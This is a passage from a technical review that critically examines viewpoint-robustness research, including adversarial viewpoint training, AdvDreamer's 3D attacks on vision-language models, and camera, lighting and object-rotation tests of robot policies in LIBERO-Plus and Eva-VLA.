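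The test objects were not among the 900 training objects, so the network learned something that applies beyond those particular shapes. In contrast, the retraining by Alcorn and colleagues had barely helped with new objects.

VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy under GMVFool from 9.0% to 59.6%. This figure is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because the network may still have failures that GMVFool does not find. Accuracy under ViewFool was almost the same, at 59.8%, but ViewFool searches in nearly the same way, so CMA-ES or several thousand random views per object would be a more independent check. Certificates from ViewRS provide some separate evidence. VIAT raised the certified accuracy of a smoothed ResNet-50 from 41% to 77%, though only for small movements around one ordinary view.

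Ruan and colleagues' results don't support their further claim that training with ViewFool instead of GMVFool makes a network overfit to that search. The ResNet-50 trained with ViewFool got 55.1% under ViewFool and 58.8% under GMVFool, so it did worse against the search it had trained on. Training with GMVFool gave better results against both searches, but the advantage under GMVFool was less than one point, which is too small to interpret with about 100 test objects.

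### Why so little reaches ObjectNet

The last two columns of the table differ in both the measure and the images, since one gives a score under search on renders and the other gives an average on photographs. To tell which of these two differences matters, we would need the trained network's average accuracy over random viewpoints of the rendered objects. Ruan and colleagues don't report it, but their other results give a rough lower bound for it.

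Before VIAT, ResNet-50 was right on 35.9% of random viewpoints. After VIAT, it was right on 59.6% of the viewpoints that GMVFool found. A search for hard viewpoints should not find easier ones than random sampling does, so accuracy on random viewpoints after VIAT must be at least about 60%. Average accuracy on the rendered objects therefore rose by at least about 24 points, if the two figures come from similar objects. VIAT raises both average and worst-case accuracy when they are measured on the same kind of image. The rise on ObjectNet must be small mainly because of its images, which could limit it in several ways.

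**Too few categories or objects.** Missing categories can't explain the result, because the ObjectNet test covers only categories that VIAT trained on. Nine objects per category were enough for a large gain on new objects from the same collection. The data can't rule out that kettles in real households vary more than those in IM3D.

Some of VIAT's gain under search comes from models getting used to rendered objects. Adding renders from ordinary views, such as hot dogs seen from above, to the training data raised accuracy under search by 10.3 points for ResNet-50, a fifth of VIAT's total gain, and by 17.4 points for ViT-B/16, about a third. There is little reason to expect this part of the gain to carry over to ObjectNet, which consists of photographs.

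But some of VIAT's benefit carries over to photographs. Ruan and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on several other datasets, again using only the categories it had trained on.

| Test images | Photographs only | With random views | VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 35.9% | 36.0% | 37.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 19.0% | 18.7% | 20.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 45.1% | 45.1% | 46.5% |
| OOWL | 51.4% | 51.2% | 52.1% |
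| Common Objects in 3D | 64.7% | 64.9% | 66.0% |
| MIRO | 57.4% | 58.8% | 65.9% |

The last three sets show real objects from several viewpoints. MIRO is the only one whose cameras cover the whole sphere around the object, and the only one with a large gain (8.5 points). This would make sense if VIAT helps with photographs from unusual viewpoints and the other two sets contain few of them. The evidence is limited, because MIRO has only 120 objects and the three sets differ in more than their viewpoints. In Objectron's videos, the gains ranged from 0.5 points for shoes to 5.5 for cameras.

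VIAT moves only the camera, so it does not prepare a network for a kettle in a bathroom or among other objects. IM3D's source images also come only from the upper hemisphere, while ObjectNet's rotations often turn an object's underside towards the camera. Both explanations are plausible, and none of these tests can distinguish between them.

The 1.5-point gain on ObjectNet may have nothing to do with viewpoint. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which are not tests of viewpoint, improved by 1.3 and 1.4 points. All three gains could reflect a slight general improvement or chance variation in a single training run.

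Existing data could settle much of this. Researchers could use ObjectNet's rotation records to check whether VIAT's gain is larger for unusual rotations. They could also run both networks on only the parts of the images inside Borji's boxes. If the gain were much larger there, backgrounds and clutter would be making a real improvement look smaller on the full images.

### Do the ImageNet-V+ scores include training objects?

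VIAT's most striking result is on ImageNet-V+, where Swin-B's score rose from 24.0% to 79.3%. But the higher score probably includes objects used in training. VIAT's training used 900 of the 1,000 objects in ImageNet-V+, and Ruan and colleagues do not say in the main text that they left those 900 out of the test. They also plot two VIAT networks in the same chart as 40 classifiers tested on the full set.

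If it does, it tells us very little about new objects. Let a be Swin-B's accuracy on the 900 training objects and b its accuracy on the other 100. With equally many images per object,

0.9a + 0.1b = 79.3%.

If VIAT had not helped at all with new objects, accuracy on them (b) would still be 24.0%, and accuracy on the other objects (a) would be 85.4%. If Swin-B were right on every image of the new objects, a would be 77.0%. Both cases are consistent with the total, so the total can't be used to tell whether VIAT helped with new objects.

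Results for other networks make pure memorisation unlikely. After VIAT, ViT-B/16 scored 75.5% on ImageNet-V+ and 83.1% under a new search on test objects it had not trained on. Ruan and colleagues do not report accuracy under this new search for Swin-B. Swin-B's certified accuracy on the test objects rose from 85% to 90%, but again only near one ordinary view.

ImageNet-V offers another check, because it uses an earlier collection of 100 objects. VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy on it by 10.8 points, from 28.2% to 39.0%. On ImageNet-V+, ResNet-50 gained 15.5 points, from 15.7% to 31.3%, while Swin-B gained 55. VIAT removed 15% of ResNet-50's errors on ImageNet-V and 18% on ImageNet-V+, so overlap between training and test objects seems to have made little difference for this network. The same may not hold for Swin-B, since transformers gained far more on ImageNet-V+ than convolutional networks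 did (44 to 64 points, compared with 14 to 24).

After VIAT, ResNet-50 correctly classified 59.6% of images under a new search but only 31.3% of ImageNet-V+. Overlap can't explain this gap, because ImageNet-V+ contains mostly familiar objects at viewpoints found against a different network, and so should have been easier. Ruan and colleagues do not comment on the discrepancy. The two tests may have used different versions of the network or different sets of categories.

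Reporting ImageNet-V+ accuracy separately for the 100 objects outside the training set would resolve the overlap question without new rendering. Those objects have about 10,000 images, as many as ImageNet-V has in total.

### Omniview-Tuning

VIAT takes a lot of computing time. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *Omniview-Tuning* that training ResNet-50 with it takes around 400 hours on one graphics processor, for just 1,000 objects. Their newer method, for image–text models such as CLIP, needs no 3D reconstruction or viewpoint search during training.

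The researchers instead prepared a fixed collection called MVCap, with 4.6 million images of about 95,000 objects. Some images are video frames of real objects, and the rest are renders of 24,495 3D models, each shown from 100 random viewpoints in the upper hemisphere. A vision-language model wrote the captions. It tended to give the same object different names as the viewpoint changed, so the researchers included the correct category in its instructions.

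Let zᵢⱼ be the list of numbers that CLIP assigns to view j of object i. Before each round of training, Omniview-Tuning computes an anchor cᵢ for each object, an average over all its views that gives more weight to views resembling several others. It then finds the five views whose lists are farthest from the anchor. Leaving out a margin, the training loss is

L_text + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ d(zᵢⱼ, cᵢ), with j running over those five views.

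L_text is CLIP's usual loss for matching images with captions, and d is a distance based on the angle between two lists of numbers. If 95 views of a kettle give similar lists and five views from behind do not, training moves only those five lists towards the rest. Training adjusts fewer than 5% of the parameters in each CLIP model.

This is also a min-max method, but it takes the maximum over a fixed list of images. It is closer to the worst-frame video score of Taori and colleagues than to GMVFool, because it can't find a failing viewpoint that isn't on the list. It also picks views by their distance from the anchor, whether or not the model gets them wrong.

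The table gives results for OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, an openly available version of CLIP, and the mean gain over all seven models that Ruan and colleagues tuned.

| Test | Kind of score | Before | After | Mean gain, seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD-CV, unusual pose | Average accuracy | 52.4% | 57.3% | 4.9 points |
| MIRO | Average accuracy | 42.3% | 50.0% | 3.2 points |
| ImageNet-V | Frozen adversarial set | 65.7% | 72.2% | 5.5 points |
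| ImageNet-V+ | Frozen adversarial set | 53.2% | 69.8% | 16.1 points |
| Search against the tuned model | Accuracy under search | not measured | not measured | not measured |

The paper on the tuned CLIP models does not report accuracy on ObjectNet either, so we can't make the side-by-side comparison that is available for VIAT. The frozen images come from searches against other networks, and a search against the tuned CLIP models would probably find harder ones.

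The training and test objects may overlap here too, because IM3D is one of MVCap's sources and Ruan and colleagues do not say that they excluded the objects in ImageNet-V+. All seven models gained more on ImageNet-V+ than on ImageNet-V. Tuning also removed a larger share of the errors on ImageNet-V+ (23 to 36%, compared with 7 to 19% on ImageNet-V), so lower starting scores don't explain the larger gains. Training on some of the test objects could explain the difference, but IM3D can supply at most about 4% of MVCap's 3D models, and the two test sets also differ in other ways.

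Ruan and colleagues also put their tuned CLIP into LLaVA-7B, a model that describes images in words, and counted how often the description named the right category. This rose from 20.4% to 26.4% on ImageNet-V+, but only from 46.4% to 46.5% on OOD-CV's photographs of unusual poses. The larger gain on ImageNet-V+ could be due to the tuned CLIP's familiarity with the objects or with renders in general. Two versions of CLIP trained to resist pixel noise did much worse than the original on ImageNet-V+, at 8.7% and 12.7%.

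Omniview-Tuning can also reduce accuracy under other kinds of shift, and averaging across test sets partly hides the losses. For the smallest OpenCLIP model, mean accuracy over five test sets with such shifts fell by only 2.6 points, but accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 61.0% to 50.3%. The model's ImageNet accuracy rose by 1.3 points, but this is no longer a zero-shot result because the tuning used ImageNet's training images.

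Choosing the five most distant views made little difference. Ruan and colleagues compared this with choosing views at random, using the same model. Mean accuracy over the four viewpoint tests was 52.6% with the most distant views, 51.5% with random views, and 51.9% when the anchor was also random. In VIAT, choosing the worst views instead of random ones had added 26 points under search but only 1.4 on ObjectNet. The choice might also have mattered more for Omniview-Tuning under a new search, where hard views should help most. Running GMVFool directly against the tuned CLIP models could test this, preferably on objects that are not in MVCap.

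## Vision-language models and robot policies under 3D changes

Researchers have to decide what counts as an error before they can calculate the average or worst-case accuracy of a vision-language model or robot policy. A classifier makes an error when its answer doesn't match the label, but vision-language models such as GPT-4o answer in sentences, and robot policies respond with movements.

### Scoring a sentence or a movement

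Multiple-choice answers can still be scored as right or wrong, but free text needs a judge. CIDEr, an older automatic score for captions, measures how closely the wording matches captions written by people, so it penalises an unusual style. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, GPT-4o had a CIDEr score of 51.2 on ordinary photographs, while the older BLIP-2 had 133.4. Yet GPT-4, acting as judge, rated their captions almost equally, at 25.0 and 24.7 out of 30.

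The judge gives up to ten points each for accuracy, confidence of tone and coherence. This score is not an error rate, because a fluent, confident caption that names the wrong animal could still get about 20 points out of 30. For questions about images, GPT-4 marks each answer only as correct or incorrect, so the result is an ordinary accuracy.

Robots are usually scored by the share of runs in which they complete the task within a step limit. Comparing a robot's movements with those of a successful run is not enough, because an arm can reach a cup by many routes.

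Chance also matters more for robots. Suppose a policy fails 4% of the time whatever the lighting. If a researcher tries 500 lighting settings once each, at least one run will almost certainly fail, even though no setting is worse than another. The researcher therefore has to repeat the run at the setting where it failed, and define worst-case success as the lowest success rate at any allowed setting.

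Each query also takes more work, because testing one setting on a robot means running a whole task. A commercial model may return only text, without the probabilities that most searches use. One workaround is to search for failures in another model and hope that they transfer to the commercial one.

### Zero-shot scores on ImageNet-V+

In 2023, Ruan and colleagues tested several vision-language models on ImageNet-V+, a fixed set of images that GMVFool had found by attacking the classifier ViT-B/16. The models matched each image to a category name, which made their answers easy to score. The IM3D column shows accuracy on renders of the same objects from many viewpoints, chosen without a search.

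| Model | ImageNet | IM3D | ImageNet-V+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 65.1% | 53.4% | 2.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 76.9% | 66.6% | 38.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 82.0% | 76.2% | 48.5% |
| BLIP-2 ViT-L/14 | 73.9% | 76.4% | 50.1% |
| BLIP-2 ViT-G/14 | 77.4% | 83.8% | 57.9% |

All but the first scored higher than the best ImageNet-trained classifier, which reached 29.4%. CLIP ResNet-50's 2.5% is so far below its score on ordinary renders that the test may have a fault.

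How robust BLIP-2 looks depends on the baseline. Compared with their ImageNet scores, CLIP ViT-L/14 lost 33.5 points and the larger BLIP-2 only 19.5. But BLIP-2 scored higher on IM3D's rendered objects than on ImageNet's photographs. Compared with their IM3D scores, the two models' losses are nearly equal, at 27.7 points for CLIP and 25.8 for BLIP-2.

These scores are averages over images found against a different network, so a search against BLIP-2 itself would probably lower its 57.9%.

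### AdvDreamer: 3D changes from a single photograph

GMVFool needs many photographs or renders of each object. AdvDreamer, the method in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, needs only one photograph:

1. One program cuts out the main object, and an image generator fills the hole it leaves in the background.
2. TripoSR, a network that estimates 3D shape from a single image, reconstructs the object. AdvDreamer then turns it by three angles, shifts it in two directions and changes its size.
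3. A second image generator puts the object back into the scene and adjusts shadows and overlaps.

TripoSR predicts the unseen back of the object, which causes more error than the gaps between a NeRF's photographs. Without a safeguard, the search often drifted towards distorted or physically impossible objects. A naturalness model therefore scores each image for realism and physical plausibility. It was trained on 120,000 generated images, which GPT-4o rated on a five-point scale and volunteers checked.

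The search looks for a distribution of the six parameters that maximises

E[ −log p(y | X′) + ½(S_real + S_plausible) ],

where X′ is the altered image, y the correct category, and the two S terms are the naturalness scores. The published formula puts a minus sign in front of these scores, which would reward unnatural images. This is probably a misprint, because the safeguard made the images more natural. The probability comes from CLIP-style matching,

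p(y | X′) = exp(s_y) / Σ exp(s_j),

where s_j measures how well the image matches the phrase "a photo of a" followed by category j.

AdvDreamer runs CMA-ES for 15 rounds. In each round it picks the ten most damaging images and updates the distribution from the five most natural of these. The search takes about 17 minutes per photograph on one graphics card. Its objective uses only the image and text encoders, not the model's generated answers. This reduces computation, but the search targets images that cause errors in the image encoder and may miss those that would make the whole model give a wrong answer.

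### How much the search adds to random changes

The table shows accuracy on 300 photographs per task. The scores for random changes and for the searched distribution are averages over ten images per photograph. The last column uses one image per photograph, taken from the centre of the searched distribution.

| Model and task | Original | Random changes | Searched distribution | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
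| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, naming objects | 98.0% | 62.6% | 54.0% | 18.0% |
| BLIP-2 ViT-G/14, naming objects | 81.0% | 55.7% | 49.1% | 15.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, answering questions | 68.6% | 56.3% | 54.3% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o, answering questions | 75.4% | 56.3% | 50.7% | 50.3% |

The 18.0% for OpenCLIP is an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy over the generated images. Random changes account for 35 of the 80 points it lost. Some of that loss may come from cutting out, reconstructing and pasting the object, whatever its pose. Putting each object through the same steps without moving it would measure this effect, much as Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from images of the same class.

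The naturalness model improved the images, but they were still far from perfect. GPT-4o's average ratings rose from 1.60 to 2.52 out of 5 for realism and from 1.39 to 2.57 for plausibility. OpenCLIP's accuracy on the searched distribution rose only from 48.6% to 54.0%, so crude image faults explain few of its errors. GPT-4o had also supplied the ratings for training, so its higher ratings aren't an independent check on the images.

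A test with 12 real objects gives better evidence. OpenCLIP recognised all of them in their normal positions and none in AdvDreamer's images. When the researchers filmed the objects in roughly the same poses as in those images, OpenCLIP was right on 51.3% of 3,807 frames. They attribute the higher accuracy on film to differences between generated and real images and to small camera movements. Like ViewFool's physical test, this one did not include random poses for comparison.

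For GPT-4o, the researchers had to search against a CLIP encoder and then test GPT-4o on the images they found. Such a transfer can overstate a model's worst-case accuracy. In the same paper, BLIP's accuracy was 17.3% on the centre images from its own search, but 30.7% on those found against OpenCLIP. OpenCLIP scored 18.0% on its own images and 34.7% on BLIP's. Accuracy was therefore 13 to 17 points higher on the transferred images than under a fresh search. This comparison is better controlled than the one for ImageNet-V+, because all the images come from the same method and the same kind of photograph.

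GPT-4o's accuracy in answering questions fell by 25 points, and random changes alone account for 19 of them. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be right, because people wrote the questions for the original photographs. For example, turning a dog around changes the right answer to "Which way is the dog facing?"

The paper also claims that GPT-4o's performance on open-ended tasks falls by nearly 50%. The judge's ratings of its captions fell by 36% on one dataset (from 25.0 to 16.1) and by 41% on another (from 24.9 to 14.6). On the first dataset, the judge rated GPT-4o-mini's captions slightly higher for the searched distribution (18.0) than for random changes (16.9).

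The researchers also built a benchmark, MM3DTBench, from 215 of AdvDreamer's images and photographs that reproduce them. Thirteen models answered multiple-choice questions and described the objects in their own words, and GPT-4 judged the descriptions. Most scored below 50%, and Claude 3 scored 30.0%. MM3DTBench is another frozen adversarial set, so these scores are averages. With 215 images, a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.4 points, so small differences between models mean little.

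### Averaged tests of newer models

*ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 vision-language models, including GPT-5. Each model sees pictures of a robot carrying out a task from start to finish, then estimates what percentage of the task is complete in one more image. That image comes from either the same camera as the earlier pictures or a different one. The benchmark has 3,325 such images from 240 runs.

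The first two columns give the average error. The others measure how well the estimates order the images in a run, where 100 is a perfect order.

| Model | Error, same view | Error, other view | Order, same view | Order, other view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.6 | 20.5 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.8 | 21.1 | 84.1 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 15.9 | 21.9 | 88.3 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.8 | 30.9 | 83.9 | 50.7 |
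| ProgressLM-3B-RL | 10.3 | 15.2 | 93.5 | 88.8 |

GPT-5 put the images in order equally well from both views, but its estimates were less accurate when the camera changed. The change hurt Qwen2.5-VL-72B much more, while the newer and smaller Qwen3-VL-32B lost about as much accuracy as GPT-5. The last model, a small one that Zhang and colleagues trained for this task, had the smallest errors from either view, so the ability does not depend on size alone.

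These are averages over planned camera views, so GPT-5 may still have a camera angle at which its estimates are much worse. The task also requires the model to match one view of a scene with another, whereas Ollikka and colleagues tested whether models could name rotated objects.

In *Lie Routing Vision Language Models for View-Robust 3D Understanding*, Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied models that receive several pictures of a room and must find or describe objects in it. They measured the average angle between the first view that shows the target and the other views. Performance fell as this angle grew, even for their own, more robust model. These results are fitted averages over existing scenes, and scenes with larger camera turns may also be harder in other ways.

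### LIBERO-Plus: planned changes for robot policies

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Researchers often test these policies in LIBERO, a simulator with 40 evaluation tasks in four groups. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven properties of these tasks, one at a time, and measured how often ten policies still succeeded. Three of the seven concern how the scene looks:

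- For the camera, they increased its distance by up to 100%, moved it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees.
- For lighting, they changed its colour and direction, the strength of highlights, and whether objects cast shadows.
- For the background, they replaced the textures of the room or work surface.

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Lighting | Background |
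|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 25.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 92.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% | 92.5% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 73.0% | 67.7% |

Of these three changes, moving the camera did the most harm to every policy tested. Fei and colleagues call the changes "modest", which fits a turn of 2 degrees but not a camera 75 degrees from its usual position. An average over this range can't show how far the camera can move before a policy starts to fail.

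The wrist camera explains part of the difference between policies. Only the external camera moves in this test, so the wrist camera still gives a familiar view. Without the wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under camera changes fell from 59.7% to 16.8%.

These are average scores, but the final benchmark's variants were selected partly by how models performed on them. Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 variants and discarded those that all or most of the models solved. After some balancing, 10,030 remained. This filter resembles the one behind ImageNet-A but had much less effect. OpenVLA-OFT scored 56.4% on the final camera tasks and 88.7% on the lighting tasks, close to its scores in the table.

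They also tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs per pair. Success was lower than if the two changes had acted independently. The product model of Abbas and Deny would therefore overestimate performance here, as it did on Zhao and colleagues' photographs.

Training on more than 20,000 varied runs raised the success rate of one version of OpenVLA-OFT under camera changes from 55.6% to 92.8%. The camera angles in training differed from those in the test by only 5 degrees, so the result shows that the policy can learn a wide range of views when it trains on nearby ones, but not that it can cope with unfamiliar views.

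Newer policies score higher overall across the seven kinds of change. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own policy, trained on the standard demonstrations, and 85.7% for π0.5. The paper adds that its method alone does not solve viewpoint changes. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the policy ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of ordinary LIBERO runs and 80.03% of the changed ones, without extra training.

### Eva-VLA: searching for changes that make a robot fail

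In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) searched for failures in the same simulator. They rotated important objects to any orientation, varied the position, width and brightness of a spot of light, or changed where an ordinary picture, such as a barcode, lay on the table. They did not move the camera.

The search uses CMA-ES to maximise

−Σ cos(aᵢ, aᵢ′) + λF.

Here aᵢ is the robot's action at step i in the unchanged scene, and aᵢ′ is its action in the changed one. F is 1 if the task fails and 0 otherwise. The cosine is highest when the two actions point the same way, so the first term guides the search before it has found any failure. Because λ is a large number, the second term makes a failure count for more than an unusual but successful route. The search tests 500 settings, ten in each of 50 rounds.

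Liu and colleagues report failure rates. The table shows these as success rates averaged over the four groups of tasks. In each pair, the first figure is for random changes and the second is for changes found by search.

| Policy | Unchanged | Object rotation | Light | Picture on the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 44.0% / 17.0% | 62.0% / 37.0% | 67.0% / 29.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 58.0% / 32.0% | 74.0% / 52.0% | 79.0% / 44.0% |
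| UniVLA | 92.7% | 50.5% / 12.0% | 87.5% / 65.5% | 85.7% / 36.2% |
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 65.0% / 14.0% | 95.0% / 88.0% | 88.0% / 54.0% |

Worst-case search changes which policy looks best. With random object rotations, π0.5 succeeds in 65% of runs and OpenVLA-OFT in 58%. With searched rotations, π0.5 drops to 14% and OpenVLA-OFT to 32%. The ranking of UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT also reverses when the search chooses where the picture is placed. Since the tasks and the kind of change are the same, these reversals are good evidence that average performance can't substitute for a worst-case measurement.

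The rotations that damage π0.5's performance seem to be concentrated in a small region. On one group of tasks, its failure rate was 98% under the distribution that the search found. When Liu and colleagues widened that distribution tenfold, the failure rate fell to 18%, the same as for random rotations.

Some of the searched rotations may make a task impossible for any robot. An upside-down bowl can't hold anything, and a gripper may be unable to pick up an object lying on its handle. A person could check whether a task is possible by steering the same arm, as human viewers do for images. After training on such cases, π0.5's failure rate under searched rotations fell from 85.8% to 56.8%, which suggests that at least some of the tasks were possible. Its failure rate in unchanged scenes rose only from 4% to 5%.

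Liu and colleagues also reproduced failures from all three kinds of change with a physical arm, using a separate task for each.

### The same policies under changed lighting

Lighting is the one visual factor that both robot studies vary, and three policies appear in both.

| Policy | LIBERO-Plus, average | Eva-VLA, random | Eva-VLA, searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 4.4% | 62.0% | 37.0% |
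| OpenVLA-OFT | 85.8% | 74.0% | 52.0% |
| UniVLA | 59.1% | 87.5% | 65.5% |

OpenVLA's average on LIBERO-Plus is far below its result under Eva-VLA's search. If both studies allowed the same lighting and the search worked well, the search result could not be higher than the average. LIBERO-Plus can change the colour and direction of light across the whole scene, while Eva-VLA adds one soft-edged spot, which is evidently much easier for OpenVLA. UniVLA shows the same pattern in the table, but it scored 69.0% on the final LIBERO-Plus tasks, so the pattern is less certain for UniVLA.

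The policy that handles lighting best also differs between the studies. OpenVLA-OFT leads on LIBERO-Plus, but UniVLA leads in Eva-VLA under both random and searched lighting, so the difference must come mainly from the kind of lighting, not from the search. Within Eva-VLA, where random and searched settings cover the same range, the search lowered success for these three policies to 22 to 25 points below the random-lighting result.

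### Models with averages only

The results above leave several newer models without a search of their own.

| Model | Averaged results | Searched results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Qwen3-VL, Intern3.5-VL | Change of camera (Zhang and colleagues) | None in these studies |
| GPT-4o | Random changes of pose, position and size (*AdvDreamer Unveils*) | Only images found against CLIP |
| ΔWAM's policy, ABot-M0 | LIBERO-Plus (*ΔWAM*, *RoboSeed*) | None in these studies |
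| π0.5 | LIBERO-Plus (*ΔWAM*); random changes (Liu and colleagues) | Object rotation, light and table picture, but not camera |

For robot policies, the most useful missing test is a search over camera positions, because moving the camera reduced performance more than changing the light or background in LIBERO-Plus. Eva-VLA's method could run this search if its three rotation angles were replaced with camera settings. This is already possible with the open policies, and at 500 settings per search it would take about as much computation as the search over object rotations.

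The error in GPT-5's progress estimate could guide a search directly, because it can rise gradually and can be measured without access to the model's probabilities. A researcher would render a robot scene, move the camera, and keep the views with the largest errors. People would then have to check that the task's progress is still visible in those views.
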